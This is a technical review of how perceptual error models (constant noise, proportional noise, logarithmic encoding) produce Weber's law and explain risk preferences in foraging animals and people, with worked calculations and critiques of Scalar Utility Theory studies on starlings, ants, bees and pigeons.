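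The dependence on range is a problem whichever error model the agent uses. At 60 dots, w would be 0.07 in the narrow condition and 0.14 in the wide one. If these values described the noise in a choice between 60 and 66 dots, the agent would be right 83% of the time with the first and 68% with the second. Constant noise has the same problem, because σ also doubles. A noise parameter fitted in one experiment can therefore be badly wrong in another that uses some of the same numbers, and one fitted to estimates may be wrong for choices.

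Range and magnitude also tend to rise together. If a simulation multiplies every payoff by 10, the range of payoffs also becomes 10 times wider. Under proportional noise, the errors grow by a factor of 10 and the agent's choices stay the same. If the 3/4 power held that far outside the ranges in the experiments, the errors would grow by a factor of only 5.6, and the agent would choose more accurately than before. A modeller can include this effect by multiplying the noise by (new width / old width)^0.75 whenever the agent moves to a new environment, but the agent then needs some way of knowing the range. People seem to adapt quickly once they know it, since a related experiment that changed the range on every trial found the same growth in error.

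### Choosing an exponent for a simulated agent

Constant noise is usually a worse default than proportional noise. The average exponent in animals is well above zero, and 31 of the 40 estimates show discrimination getting harder as magnitude rises. The exponents for people's judgements of number and loudness are much closer to 1 than to 0. Constant noise is defensible for a bee choosing between fairly sweet nectars, or when the options cover such a narrow range that the exponent hardly matters. If all payoffs lie between 90 and 110, for instance, proportional noise varies by only 10% either side of its middle value.

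An exponent of 1 is a sensible starting point when nobody has measured the species and quantity in question. But it is an average over animals that differ widely, so a result that holds only at exactly 1 deserves little confidence. Running the simulation with exponents of 0.5, 1 and 2 covers most of what experimenters have found. These exponents produce very different agents, even when the modeller makes their errors equal in the middle of the range. If the standard deviation is 10 at a magnitude of 100, then at a magnitude of 1,000 it is about 32 with an exponent of 0.5, 100 with an exponent of 1, and 1,000 with an exponent of 2.

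## Why error might grow with magnitude, and what choices can reveal about it

In the average animal experiment, errors grow roughly in proportion to magnitude, but this doesn't show why they grow. The observer's internal scale may match the physical one, with noise that increases with magnitude. Or the internal scale may be compressed, so that large quantities are represented closer together and the same amount of noise confuses them more often. Both explanations produce Weber's law, and a record of someone's choices can hardly distinguish them.

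### Two routes to the same law

Under proportional noise, the magnitudes cancel, so accuracy depends only on the ratio between the two options. Writing r for b/a, it is

Φ((r − 1) / (w√(1 + r²)))

Under logarithmic encoding, the agent's percept of x is ln x + νε, where ν is a standard deviation that stays the same at every magnitude. Its percepts of b and a differ by ln(b/a) on average, so it picks the larger option with the same probability as an agent whose percepts carry a lognormal factor:

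Φ(ln(b/a) / (√2 ν))

This also depends only on the ratio. At a threshold of 75% correct choices, the just-noticeable difference is a(exp(0.954ν) − 1), which is 10% of a when ν = 0.1.

When w and ν are both 0.1, the accuracies given by the two formulas never differ by more than about 0.2 percentage points. For 10 against 12, for example, they give 90.0% and 90.1% correct. Even an experimenter who knew the noise level in advance and tested only the most informative ratio (about 10 to 14.5) would need roughly 20,000 choices for the difference to reach two standard errors. The models differ clearly only when errors are much larger.

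When ν is small, constant Gaussian noise on the logarithm of a quantity is nearly the same as proportional noise on the quantity itself, because undoing the logarithm turns ln x + νε into x·exp(νε), and exp(νε) is close to 1 + νε. The choice between "Gaussian noise" and "Weber's law" can therefore come down to the scale on which the programmer adds the noise. For example, if an agent stores sound levels in decibels, a logarithmic unit, and the programmer adds constant noise with a standard deviation of 1 decibel, the agent obeys Weber's law for intensity, with a w of about 0.23.

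Whether an agent's scale is linear or logarithmic matters when it combines percepts before deciding. Suppose it has to find the middle of 10 and 90 by averaging its two percepts. An agent with a linear scale will answer about 50 and one with a logarithmic scale about 30, even though they discriminate equally well.

### What ratings add

Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli (2024), in *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli*, show that the ambiguity extends well beyond these two models. They describe an observer by two functions: μ(x), the average internal response to a stimulus x, and σ(x), the standard deviation of that response. A small change in x is easy to detect if it moves the average response a long way relative to the noise, so they measure sensitivity as

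D(x) = |μ′(x)| / σ(x)

where μ′ is the slope of μ. Weber's law holds whenever D(x) is proportional to 1/x. Their three examples all satisfy it:

| Average response | Standard deviation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| ln x | ν | 1/(νx) |
| x | wx | 1/(wx) |
| (ln x + c)² | ln x + c | 2/x |

The first two rows are logarithmic encoding and proportional noise. The third describes a neuron that signals by its number of spikes, when the spike count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean (c is a constant). Infinitely many other pairs of μ and σ give the same D, because σ can be set to μ′/D for any average response μ that rises smoothly with x. Discrimination experiments measure D, the ratio of slope to noise, so they can't determine either one separately.

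An independent measurement of μ would resolve this, and Zhou and colleagues propose using ratings. Starting in the 1950s, the psychologist S. S. Stevens and others asked people to rate how intense a stimulus felt, and found that the average rating rises as a power of the physical intensity. The exponent ranges from about 0.33 for the brightness of a small light to 3.5 for electric shocks to the fingertips. If the average rating measures the average response, then μ(x) is proportional to x^β, and its slope is proportional to x^(β−1). The sensitivity is then proportional to 1/x only if σ(x) is also proportional to x^β.

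So on this account the noise is proportional to the average internal response, whatever the exponent. That counts against logarithmic encoding, but it also differs slightly from noise proportional to the stimulus. With an exponent of 0.33, an eightfold increase in light only doubles the average response, and the noise doubles with it. The account also predicts that the spread of people's ratings of a stimulus is proportional to the average rating. Zhou and colleagues cite several older studies that found this, including one in which ratings of a 1,000-hertz tone had a nearly constant coefficient of variation over a wide range of intensities.

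The researchers then went beyond the range where Weber's law holds, using published thresholds and ratings for sweetness, saltiness, visual contrast and the loudness of noise and of pure tones. For each attribute, they predicted the ratings from the measured thresholds and an assumed form of noise. The best predictions came from noise with a variance of μ + g²μ², which behaves like Poisson noise when the response is weak and like proportional noise when it is strong. Constant noise was generally second best. Predictions were poor for contrast with purely proportional noise and for saltiness with pure Poisson noise. These predictions are partly fits, because the researchers adjusted up to three numbers for each attribute to match the ratings.

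The bigger worry is the assumption that ratings directly report the internal response. Other psychologists have argued that people transform their sensations again when they turn them into numbers. If so, ratings don't reveal μ and the ambiguity returns. Zhou and colleagues themselves treat some judgements as uninformative. They suspect that when people compare clearly different stimuli, for example to find the midpoint between two, the answer reflects sensitivity added up over the interval. Under Weber's law, that sum is logarithmic for every representation in the table. If they are right, a person could put the midpoint of 10 and 90 near 30 without having a logarithmic scale.

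*Weber's Law Doesn't Imply Concave Representations or Concave Judgments* works out another reason why numerical estimates are ambiguous. A sensible observer who knows that some weights are more common than others will pull each estimate towards the common ones. Suppose the logarithms of the weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the observer's error on the logarithm is 0.25. The average estimate is then proportional to the true weight raised to the power 0.8, so doubling the weight multiplies the estimate by only 1.74. If the observer instead treats all weights as equally likely, the average estimate is proportional to the true weight, even under logarithmic encoding. This difference comes entirely from what the observer expects, because a lognormal percept and its logarithm carry the same information. The paper's derivation makes the noise model look responsible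 by pairing the first result with proportional noise and the second with logarithmic encoding.

The shape of the accuracy curve is more useful for ruling out constant noise than for choosing between the alternatives. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2026), in *Psychometric functions for temporal discrimination*, had people judge whether two sounds lasted equally long, and collected 45 data sets of 1,200 trials each. They fitted two curves to each set, one symmetric in duration and the other in the logarithm of duration. The curve symmetric in duration fitted better in only seven sets, about as often as it did for data simulated from the logarithmic curve.

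That is good evidence against an error of constant size in milliseconds, but it does not favour logarithmic encoding over proportional noise, because proportional noise also gives a lopsided curve. With proportional noise and w = 0.1, an agent distinguishes 400 from 500 milliseconds 94% of the time and 600 from 500 only 90%. Logarithmic encoding gives the same figures to the nearest per cent. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana say that their question is a practical one about fitting curves, and that experiments on the internal representation of time have had mixed results.

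### Louder sounds, faster choices

Response times provide information that accuracy does not. In *The mechanistic foundation of Weber's law*, Pardo-Vazquez, Castiñeiras-de Saa and colleagues (2019) trained five rats to report which ear was receiving the louder sound. The average level of the two sounds was 20, 40 or 60 decibels. A given difference in decibels corresponds to a fixed ratio of sound pressures, so Weber's law predicts the same accuracy at all three levels. As a group, the rats did not depart significantly from this prediction, although two performed differently at 20 decibels, one better and one worse.

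The rats answered faster when both sounds were louder. The whole distribution of response times shrank by a common factor, and uniformly stretching one distribution reproduced more than 99% of the variation in the shape of another. Pardo-Vazquez and colleagues then looked for models that could produce this pattern, within a broad class in which a fluctuating signal triggers a choice when it reaches a bound. They found two kinds, and dismissed one as biologically implausible because it requires a precise match between unrelated processes.

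In the other, neurons for each ear fire at a rate proportional to a power of the sound pressure, and their spikes have Poisson-like variability. The animal keeps a running total of the difference between the two ears, without forgetting, and chooses when the total reaches a fixed bound. Raising both sound pressures by the same factor multiplies both firing rates by a common factor. Doubling the rate of a Poisson process is statistically the same as playing it at double speed, so the total reaches the correct bound with the same probability as before, only sooner. The exponent fitted to the rats was 0.089, so an extra 20 decibels, which is ten times the sound pressure, would raise the firing rates by 23% and shorten the decision by about 19%.

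The rats' response times show that logarithmic encoding fails here, which their choices alone would not have shown. If the firing rates followed the logarithm of the pressure, the difference in rates between the ears would be the same at every level, and the rats should have taken equally long over quiet and loud pairs.

The mechanism also differs from simple proportional noise. At any instant, the standard deviation of a spike count grows with the square root of its mean, more slowly than Weber's law requires. The law holds only because the animal listens longer when evidence arrives slowly. Pardo-Vazquez and colleagues reasoned that it should break down if the sound stopped too early, so they tested four rats at 20 and 40 decibels with sounds of limited length. Accuracy fell as the sounds became shorter, and it fell faster at the quieter level. This is the most persuasive part of the study,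 because there is no reason to expect this result if noise is simply proportional to intensity.

How far the result extends is less clear. The pattern of response times also held in nine people and in four rats that discriminated odours. But the researchers had excluded four other people who were biased or did not follow Weber's law, and they used only the odour concentrations where the law held. In Scott and colleagues' experiments, rats also made more errors with larger numbers of flashes, although the experimenters set the length of each trial. Stopping when there is enough evidence could explain those errors only if the rats decided before the flashes ended.

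If a simulated agent controls how long it looks, Poisson noise and a fixed bound will produce Weber's law without a proportional term in the code, and will also give realistic response times. An agent that takes one quick look at each option needs the proportional term.

### Networks and swarms

Other models also produce Weber's law from how a decision unfolds. *Weber’s Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* simulates a network of 1,000 neurons that includes two groups of 100, one for each option. Each group receives random input whose average is proportional to the stimulus. All the neurons receive the same inhibition, which grows with the square of the network's total activity, so when one group becomes more active it suppresses the other. The first group to reach 50 spikes per second determines the choice.

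The difference between inputs required for the network to be correct 75% of the time grew roughly linearly with their size. When one input was 6, the other had to be 7.29, a Weber fraction of about 21%. The fraction varied somewhat, and was lowest for medium inputs and higher for small and large ones. At 85% correct, the relationship was no longer linear. The network's behavior therefore fits Weber's law near the threshold, but not the broader principle that accuracy depends only on the ratio between inputs.

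The curvature resembles that in measurements of hearing, and with some background activity added, the model matched a classic data set on pure tones. That match is fairly weak evidence, because the conversion from the model's input units to decibels was arbitrary. The model also cannot explain vision in dim light, where the Weber fraction in old experiments was up to 70 times as large as in brighter light. The model shows only that competition between neurons could produce Weber's law.

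The competing units can be bees instead of neurons. In *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, Reina, Bose and colleagues (2018) simulated a honeybee swarm choosing a nest. Scouts discover a site at a rate proportional to its quality and recruit other bees by dancing for it. They also send stop signals to bees that dance for rival sites, and abandon poor sites sooner than good ones. The swarm has chosen when enough bees back the same site.

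The smallest difference in quality that the simulated swarm could reliably detect was proportional to the average quality of the sites. The errors come from chance events among a limited number of bees, not from any bee misperceiving a site. Larger swarms make fewer errors, and by the fitted curve, going from 50 bees to 500 cuts the detectable difference to about a quarter. More signalling between bees speeds up the decision but raises the Weber fraction. The ratio effect probably has a similar origin to the one in the rats. Better sites raise the rates of discovery, dancing and stop signals together, which speeds up the contest but leaves the odds roughly the same. The simulated swarms did decide sooner when the sites were better.

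These are predictions about bees, and they hold only for the link between quality and behaviour that Reina and colleagues assumed. They know of one study that looked for Weber's law in a real colony. It tested house-hunting rock ants and did not find the law. They suggest that the ants face less pressure to choose well the first time, because a colony that splits between two nests can later reunite in the better one.

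Errors in judging one quantity may also follow Weber's law because errors in judging another do. An animal that maximises its rate of reward has to judge delays as well as amounts. Namboodiri, Mihalas and Hussain Shuler (2014), in *A temporal basis for Weber's law in value perception*, show theoretically that proportional errors in timing can produce proportional errors in perceived value. Their model predicts that individuals with a more precise sense of time will also perceive the size of rewards more precisely, and that the size of this effect depends on the rewards they have had before.

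### The best use of a limited number of levels

A different kind of explanation asks what proportional error is good for. Suppose a sense organ can register only a fixed number of levels and rounds every stimulus to the nearest one. Wilkes (2015), in *Reverse first principles*, a master's thesis on the purposes Weber's law might serve, gives a short version of an argument by Portugal and Svaiter. The worst error between two neighbouring levels, x₁ and x₂, occurs halfway between them. Relative to the stimulus, it is

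(x₂ − x₁) / (x₂ + x₁)

Moving a level to narrow one gap widens the gap on its other side, so the largest relative error is minimized when every gap has the same relative error. This requires a constant ratio between neighbouring levels, which is Weber's law.

With 11 levels between 1 and 1,024, for example, the best arrangement is 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which keeps the relative error to at most a third. If the levels were evenly spaced, about 102 apart, the organ would register a stimulus of 52 as either 1 or 103, an error of 98%.

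But the conclusion depends on measuring errors in relative terms. In absolute terms, the evenly spaced levels are never off by more than about 51, while the doubling levels can be off by 256. An animal that loses one unit of food for each unit of error should prefer even spacing. Without a separate reason why relative error matters to the animal, the argument is close to circular.

Even among measures of relative error, small changes alter which spacing of levels is best. Wilkes shows that a constant ratio between levels is best if the measure adds up each stimulus's relative distance from both neighbouring levels. If it counts only the distance to the nearer level, which is arguably more natural, the best spacing is similar but doesn't quite follow Weber's law. He judges that most reasonable-sounding measures do not lead to the law.

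Wilkes also invented a deliberately unconvincing criterion that rewards a sense organ for having equal worst-case errors in all its gaps, however large those errors are. The best design by this criterion again follows Weber's law. When he simulated natural selection, populations reached the law more readily under this criterion than under the better-motivated ones. Showing that a trait is optimal by some measure is therefore weak evidence about why it evolved.

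Levels spaced this way also blur the distinction between linear and logarithmic scales. Wilkes gives the example of Linux, which allocates memory in blocks whose sizes are powers of two. A request for 2,000 pages gets a block of 2,048, which is a one followed by eleven zeros in binary. The whole binary number gives the block's size, and the number of zeros gives the base-2 logarithm of that size. If the brain stores quantities similarly, the question of which scale it uses may have no single answer.

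### Errors that arise in comparing and calculating

The models so far attach an error to each stimulus or to the signals it produces. Mezzadri and Woodford (2026), in *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons*, found that the error can also depend on which numbers people see together. Their 112 participants saw seven pairs of numbers in quick succession, one number on the left and one on the right, and then said which side had the higher average or, in half of the trials, the lower. The experiment paired the same sets of numbers differently across conditions. In one condition, each number appeared beside another of similar size, and in the others, some large numbers appeared beside small ones.

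People were right 74% of the time with similar pairs and 52% to 53% of the time with mismatched ones, barely better than guessing. An agent that perceives each number with its own error and adds up the perceived values on each side cannot reproduce this, because re-pairing the numbers changes neither total. This rules out constant noise, proportional noise and logarithmic encoding, at least in their simple forms and for this task.

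Mezzadri and Woodford considered two explanations. The noise in comparing a pair may grow with the difference between its two numbers, or people may distort the difference, for instance by giving large differences too much weight. After excluding six people who did poorly on easy trials, they sorted the remaining 106 into two groups by their patterns of answers, without reference to any model. The variable-noise models best fitted most of the 54 people in the first group. A model that distorts each difference by raising it to a power best fitted almost all of the 52 people in the second. When the researchers added models that combine the two mechanisms, the combined models best fitted most people in both groups.

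The variable noise here depends on the gap between two numbers rather than their size, so it does not quite follow Weber's law. A pair such as 80 and 82 would produce little of this noise but a lot of proportional noise. The result is still a reason to avoid fitting a single error model to pooled data. Two people with similar overall accuracy may make different kinds of mistakes, and a model fitted to their average may describe neither of them.

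Vision cannot be the main source of these errors, because the numbers were printed digits. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that much of the noise in human behaviour arises in computation, after sensory processing and before the response. In one experiment it describes, people combined several visual cues to decide on a category, and about two-thirds of the noise came from random variation in how they combined the cues. Sensory noise contributed more in a visual search study when viewing time was short.

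Choices between gambles provide further evidence. When two gambles have similar average payoffs, people who see the same pair again reverse their choice about a quarter of the time, even though they are shown every amount and probability. But they are rarely inconsistent when one gamble is better in every respect. Sanborn and colleagues give the example of a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10, against a 10% chance of £30 and a 15% chance of £10. In two studies of such pairs, choices were inconsistent only 2.4% and 5.5% of the time. An agent that computes the value of each gamble and then adds noise to it would err as often on this pair as on any other whose average payoffs differ by £1.

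This complicates the advice to add noise to physical quantities instead of utilities. That approach avoids an arbitrary zero, but it leaves out any error the agent makes in working out what those quantities are worth.

Sanborn and colleagues also question whether the noise is Gaussian and independent from one judgement to the next. When people tried to tap a key every three seconds, 1,000 times in a row, most changes between successive intervals were small, but very large ones were more common than a Gaussian distribution allows. The errors were also correlated over long stretches of trials. The researchers think both patterns arise because the brain explores possible answers by random steps, each starting from the last. This explanation is more speculative than the patterns, and most of the evidence for them comes from estimates, not from choices between two options. Earlier trials had almost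 no influence on the rats in the loudness experiment.

Correlated errors would matter most to an agent that learns by averaging. If the errors are independent, averaging 100 percepts reduces the typical error to a tenth of that of a single percept. If each error instead carries over 90% of the previous one, with enough new noise to keep the overall spread the same, averaging 100 percepts reduces the typical error only to about 41%.

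## Foraging animals choosing between steady and variable rewards

Foraging animals often choose between a food source that always yields the same amount and one whose yield varies. If both give the same amount on average, an animal that only wants to maximise its intake should be indifferent between them, but in experiments many animals prefer one. Biologists call an animal risk averse if it prefers the steady source and risk prone if it prefers the variable one. Proportional noise can produce such preferences even in an agent with no attitude to risk. Constant noise can also produce them, but only at some odds.

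The idea that errors grow in proportion to the quantity being estimated began with research on timing. *Scalar Expectancy Theory and Weber's Law in Animal Timing* (Gibbon, 1977) proposed that an animal's estimates of the time until food arrives have a constant coefficient of variation, so their spread doubles when the wait doubles. *Accuracy of memory for amount in the foraging starling* (Bateson and Kacelnik, 1995) remarked that psychologists let errors grow with the stimulus, while behavioural ecologists still either ignored errors or gave them the same size at every magnitude. *Risky Choice and Weber's Law* (Kacelnik and Brito e Abreu, 1998) then applied proportional errors to remembered amounts of food as well as delays. Biologists now call this account Scalar Utility Theory.

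### A sure 10 against 5 or 15

Rosenström, Wiesner and Houston (2016) set out the theory in full in *Scalar utility theory and proportional processing*. The animal remembers each outcome with normally distributed noise whose standard deviation is proportional to the outcome's size. Its memory of a risky option is a mixture of the distributions for the separate outcomes, weighted by their true probabilities. To choose, it draws one sample from its memory of each option and takes the option with the larger sample. In papers on the theory, the symbol for w is γ.

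Drawing from a mixture amounts to two steps. First one of the risky option's outcomes comes to mind, as often as it really occurs, and then the agent recalls its size with some error. If the safe option pays m and the risky one pays mᵢ with probability pᵢ, the agent picks the safe option with probability

Σ pᵢ Φ((m − mᵢ) / (w√(m² + mᵢ²)))

For constant noise, √2 σ replaces the expression under the fraction line.

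Suppose the safe option yields 10 and the risky one yields 5 or 15 with equal probability. The proportional agent has w = 0.25, which corresponds to a Weber fraction of about 27%, and the constant-noise agent has σ = 2.5, so their errors match at a reward of 10.

| | Constant noise, σ = 2.5 | Proportional noise, w = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe 10 wins against a remembered 5 | 92.1% | 96.3% |
| Safe 10 wins against a remembered 15 | 7.9% | 13.4% |
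| Safe option chosen overall | 50% | 54.8% |

Under constant noise, the agent mistakes 5 for more than 10 exactly as often as it mistakes 15 for less than 10, so the two errors cancel for any value of σ. The proportional agent remembers 15 much less precisely than 5, so it mistakes 15 for less than 10 more often than it mistakes 5 for more than 10. As a result, it chooses the safe option more often.

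The mixture's shape shows the same asymmetry. Half of the agent's memories of the risky option are centered on 5, with a standard deviation of 1.25, and the other half on 15, with a standard deviation of 3.75. The long upper tail keeps the mean at 10, but the median is only 7.5. Most draws from the risky option are therefore below the mean, and a few are very large. A very large draw wins only one comparison, as any other winning draw does, so its extra size doesn't make the agent choose the risky option more often.

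The preference is weak, and more noise does not make it much stronger. The safe option's share peaks at 55.7%, when w is about 0.36, then falls towards 50% as the agent loses the ability to tell any of the amounts apart. It stays above 53% between w = 0.2 and w = 0.8. An experimenter would need more than 400 choices for a share of 54.8% to be two standard errors above chance, and could still infer very little about w from the result. Houston and Wiesner (2020) had the same difficulty in *Gains v. losses, or context dependence generated by confusion?*, which compared the theory with three experiments on starlings. A w of 0.2 agreed reasonably well with two of them, and larger values did no better.

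### Why indifference falls at the geometric mean

To find the safe amount that makes the agent indifferent, look for the m that beats the smaller outcome as often as it loses to the larger one. Accuracy under proportional noise depends only on ratios, so this happens when

m / 5 = 15 / m

which gives m = √75, or 8.66, the geometric mean of 5 and 15. The value of w drops out. Under constant noise the two differences have to be equal instead, and indifference falls at the ordinary average of 10. An agent with logarithmic encoding that compares single draws is also indifferent at 8.66, so this experiment cannot separate logarithmic encoding from proportional noise any better than simple discrimination can.

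The result holds only when the risky option has two equally likely outcomes and errors are symmetrical. As a counterexample, Rosenström and colleagues describe a risky option that yields 1 two-thirds of the time and 5 otherwise. Its geometric mean is 1.71, but an agent with w = 0.5 chooses a sure 1.71 about 54% of the time rather than 50%. (The paper gives 46%, which is how often the agent chooses the risky option.) They add that such deviations are usually small.

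For delays, the agent prefers the smaller quantity, so every comparison is reversed. If the safe option is a wait of 10 seconds and the risky one is a wait of 5 or 15, the agent with w = 0.25 picks the risky option 54.8% of the time. The same mechanism therefore makes animals risk averse for amounts and risk prone for delays, roughly as experimenters had found. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) reports that a 1996 survey of the evidence showed an almost universal preference for variable delays, and mostly aversion or indifference to variable amounts.

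Bateson and Kacelnik (1995) tested both predictions in *Preferences for fixed and variable food sources*. In one treatment, starlings chose between five units of food and an even chance of three or seven. In the other, they always received five units and chose between a 20-second delay and an even chance of 2.5 or 60.5 seconds. They weakly avoided the variable amount and strongly preferred the variable delay, although it made them wait 31.5 seconds on average. The theory predicts the direction of both preferences, the second because the geometric mean of the two variable delays is only 12.3 seconds. But it greatly underestimates the strength of the second preference, since no value of w raises the variable option's predicted share above about 54% for these delays.

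### Uneven odds

Kacelnik and Brito e Abreu state in their summary that their approach predicts risk aversion for any desirable outcome, and several later papers repeat the claim. The claim holds when the risky option has two equally likely outcomes and the same average as the safe one. Rosenström and colleagues show that when the odds are uneven, the theory can predict a preference for the risky option, a preference for the safe one, or no preference.

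The table below shows the percentage of choices that go to the safe option. The safe option always yields 10, and each risky option yields 10 on average.

| Risky option | No noise | Constant noise, σ = 2.5 | Proportional noise, w = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 15, even odds | 50 | 50 | 55 |
| 12 (80%) or 2 (20%) | 20 | 43 | 44 |
| 8 (80%) or 18 (20%) | 80 | 57 | 60 |

The column without noise shows the effect of the decision rule alone. An agent that recalls one outcome perfectly chooses the risky option whenever that outcome is above 10. It therefore prefers risky options that usually yield slightly more than the safe one and occasionally far less, and it prefers the safe option when the risky one usually yields slightly less and occasionally far more. Both kinds of noise pull these preferences towards 50%. In this table, proportional noise also raises the safe option's share of choices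 by a few percentage points. Once w exceeds about 0.43, this is enough to make the agent prefer a sure 10 even to the option that usually yields 12. Constant noise never reverses that preference.

Risk aversion at uneven odds is therefore poor evidence of proportional noise. In *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings*, for instance, the birds chose between two pellets for certain and a variable option that gave one pellet two-thirds of the time and four pellets otherwise. The experimenters picked these amounts to make the payoff as variable as possible, relative to its mean, without empty or very large rewards. That suited their purpose of comparing individual birds, but the predicted choices are similar with either kind of noise or none. Proportional noise with w = 0.25 predicts 65% safe choices, and constant noise matched at two pellets (σ = 0.5)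 predicts 62%. An agent with no noise would choose the safe option 67% of the time.

The rule for delays has the same exception. Houston and Rosenström use the starlings' delays of 2.5 and 60.5 seconds and make the long one three times as likely as the short one, so the average is 46 seconds. Against a fixed delay of 46 seconds, an agent with w = 0.25 picks the variable option only 42% of the time. The agent becomes risk prone again when the noise increases to a w above about 0.47.

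### One draw or many

The theory combines a noise model with a rather strange decision rule, in which the animal recalls one visit to each feeder and compares the two. An animal that has visited a feeder hundreds of times could do better. If it averaged many unbiased draws from memory for each option, its estimates of a sure 10 and of a risky 5 or 15 would both approach 10, and its preference would disappear. With w = 0.25, averaging ten draws per option cuts the safe option's share from 54.8% to 50.8%. When the risky outcomes are not equally likely, constant noise also produces a preference, and averaging removes that too.

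Houston and Wiesner, citing Kacelnik and Brito e Abreu, write that the risk aversion does not depend on drawing a single sample. For an agent that averages its draws, this is true only in that a trace of the risk aversion remains after any finite number of draws. Other ways of combining draws make the risk aversion stronger. An agent that compared the medians of many draws would choose the safe option nearly every time, since the median of the risky memories is 7.5. So would an agent that averaged on a logarithmic scale, where the average of 5 and 15 is 8.66. The noise model alone therefore does not determine whether an agent will be risk averse, or how strongly.

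A single draw also limits how strong any preference can be when the variable option's two outcomes are equally likely. The steady option can beat the smaller outcome every time but the larger one at most half the time, so it can be chosen at most 75% of the time. Black garden ants exceeded this limit in *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* (De Agrò, Grimwade and colleagues, 2021). Each ant made eight trips to feeders, alternating between a steady one and a variable one marked with different scents, and then chose between the two scents in a Y-shaped maze with no food in it. The steady feeder held a 0.55 molar sugar solution, and the variable one alternated between 0.1 and 1.0 molar, for the same average. Of 64 ants, 58 (91%) chose the steady feeder's scent. For these concentrations, Scalar Utility Theory never predicts more than about 58%.

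Yet the theory's indifference point fits the ants' choices well. When De Agrò and colleagues offered a steady 0.3 against a variable 0.1 or 0.9, which have equal geometric means, the ants chose the steady feeder an estimated 53.5% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The variable feeder averaged 0.5, so the ants gave up a good deal of sugar by not favouring it. Most ants did choose the variable feeder in a further experiment where it never offered less than the steady one, so they had no general dislike of variable food.

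An agent that averages on a logarithmic scale would behave much like these ants, with a strong preference when the arithmetic means match and no preference when the geometric means match. It would also fit the starlings. A 20-second delay is far from the variable option's geometric mean of 12.3, while five units of food are close to the geometric mean of three and seven, about 4.6. Houston and Rosenström object that such explanations assume, without independent evidence, that animals average their perceptions. The objection is fair, though the ants' 91% is some evidence that they combined several memories. It is not conclusive, because ants react strongly to a poor solution after a better one, and the memory of a disappointment could have kept them away from the variable scent. Scalar Utility Theory also describes animals that have finished learning, and eight trips may be too few for that.

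Pigeons choosing between two variable delays provide similar evidence. If one option makes the bird wait 4 or 12 seconds and the other 8 or 24, all at even odds, an agent that draws one delay from each option will compare 12 seconds with 8 a quarter of the time. It will then choose the option with the longer average delay, even if its memory is perfect. Houston and Rosenström compared the theory with an experiment that used delays in this pattern. The pigeons rarely chose the option with the longer average delay. No value of w reproduced this, so the error lies in the decision rule rather than the amount of noise.

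### A sure 3 against a likely 4

Some of the most direct evidence that perceptual error affects risk-taking comes from an experiment that deliberately varied the error. In *Perceptual accuracy and conflicting effects of certainty on risk-taking behaviour*, Shafir, Reich and colleagues (2008) had people and honeybees learn about their options by experience. One choice was between a certain reward of 3 and an 80% chance of 4, with a 20% chance of nothing. Both species tended to take the risk when the rewards were easy to tell apart, but became risk averse when telling them apart was hard. According to Rosenström and colleagues, people saw the rewards as numerals in the easy version and as dots in the hard one.

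Shafir and colleagues had reason to expect this, because an agent that confuses 3 with 4 will choose the sure 3 more often. An agent that recalls one outcome per option without error will choose the sure 3 only when it recalls an empty reward from the risky option, which happens 20% of the time. If it still recognises an empty reward but cannot tell 3 from 4, it will choose the sure 3 in those cases and in half of the others, or 60% of the time.

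The two noise models give much weaker results. In the table, σ is three times w, so agents perceive the sure reward with the same amount of noise under both models.

| w | σ | Safe choices, proportional noise (%) | Safe choices, constant noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 21.8 | 20.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 36.9 | 33.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 47.1 | 43.9 |
| 1 | 3 | 50.5 | 47.8 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 50.7 | 48.6 |
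| 3 | 9 | 50.5 | 49.4 |

As constant noise grows, the agent moves towards indifference but never past it. With proportional noise, the safe share rises above 50% at a w of about 0.8 and peaks just below 51%. Much of this small difference comes from the empty reward, which the proportional agent remembers without error. A constant-noise agent that also remembered the empty reward without error would end up about a tenth of a percentage point above 50%.

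The theory therefore predicts the direction of the change correctly, but people's risk aversion in the hard task was clearly stronger than it allows, as Houston and Rosenström point out. The same number, w, determines how well the agent tells 3 from 4 and how well it tells 3 from nothing. When w is large enough for the agent to confuse 3 with 4, about a quarter of its memories of the sure 3 fall below zero, and it rates them below an empty reward, a mistake no animal is likely to make. Rosenström and colleagues suggest either giving up strict proportionality or letting stimuli differ in more than one dimension.

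The theory's second shortfall is that, with ordinary normal distributions, it reproduces the switch from risk-taking to caution but not the "certainty effect", a greater tendency to choose the 3 when it is certain than when it is merely a little more likely than the 4. The test compares the choice between a certain 3 and an 80% chance of 4 with one where both probabilities are a quarter as large, a 25% chance of 3 and a 20% chance of 4. Shafir and colleagues found the certainty effect when discrimination was hard, and the reverse when it was easy. An agent with perfect memory clearly shows the reverse, choosing the 3 in 20% of cases when it is certain and 50% when it is not. As proportional noise grows, the gap narrows to almost nothing but never changes sign. At w = 1 the figures are 50.5% and 51.3%.

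Keeping remembered rewards above zero fixes most of this. With a lognormal factor instead of normal noise, the agent always recognises an empty reward, and its share of safe choices approaches 60% as the noise grows. When the standard deviation of the factor's logarithm is 1, the agent chooses a sure 3 about 54% of the time and the 25% chance of 3 about 52% of the time, so the certainty effect appears. Rosenström and colleagues report similar improvements when they cut off the normal distributions at zero, and larger ones with the inverse Gaussian, a skewed distribution that is always positive. The shape of the noise hardly matters in most of their other examples, but modellers should check it if their simulations include empty rewards.

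### Probability matching

Animals and people often fail to settle on the better of two options even when they have plenty of evidence. If one option pays off two-thirds of the time and the other one-third, they may choose the first about two-thirds of the time rather than every time. Psychologists call this probability matching.

Scalar Utility Theory predicts it almost exactly. When both options pay 3 if they pay at all, Rosenström and colleagues calculate that an agent with w = 0.5 chooses the better one 65.9% of the time. But this success owes nothing to Weber's law. An agent with perfect memory that recalls one outcome from each option, and tosses a coin when they are equal, chooses the better option with probability

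(1 + p₁ − p₂) / 2

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each option pays. For two-thirds and one-third this is exactly two-thirds. Constant noise with σ = 1.5 gives 64%. Both kinds of noise only blur a result that the single draw produces, and an agent that averaged enough draws would choose the better option every time.

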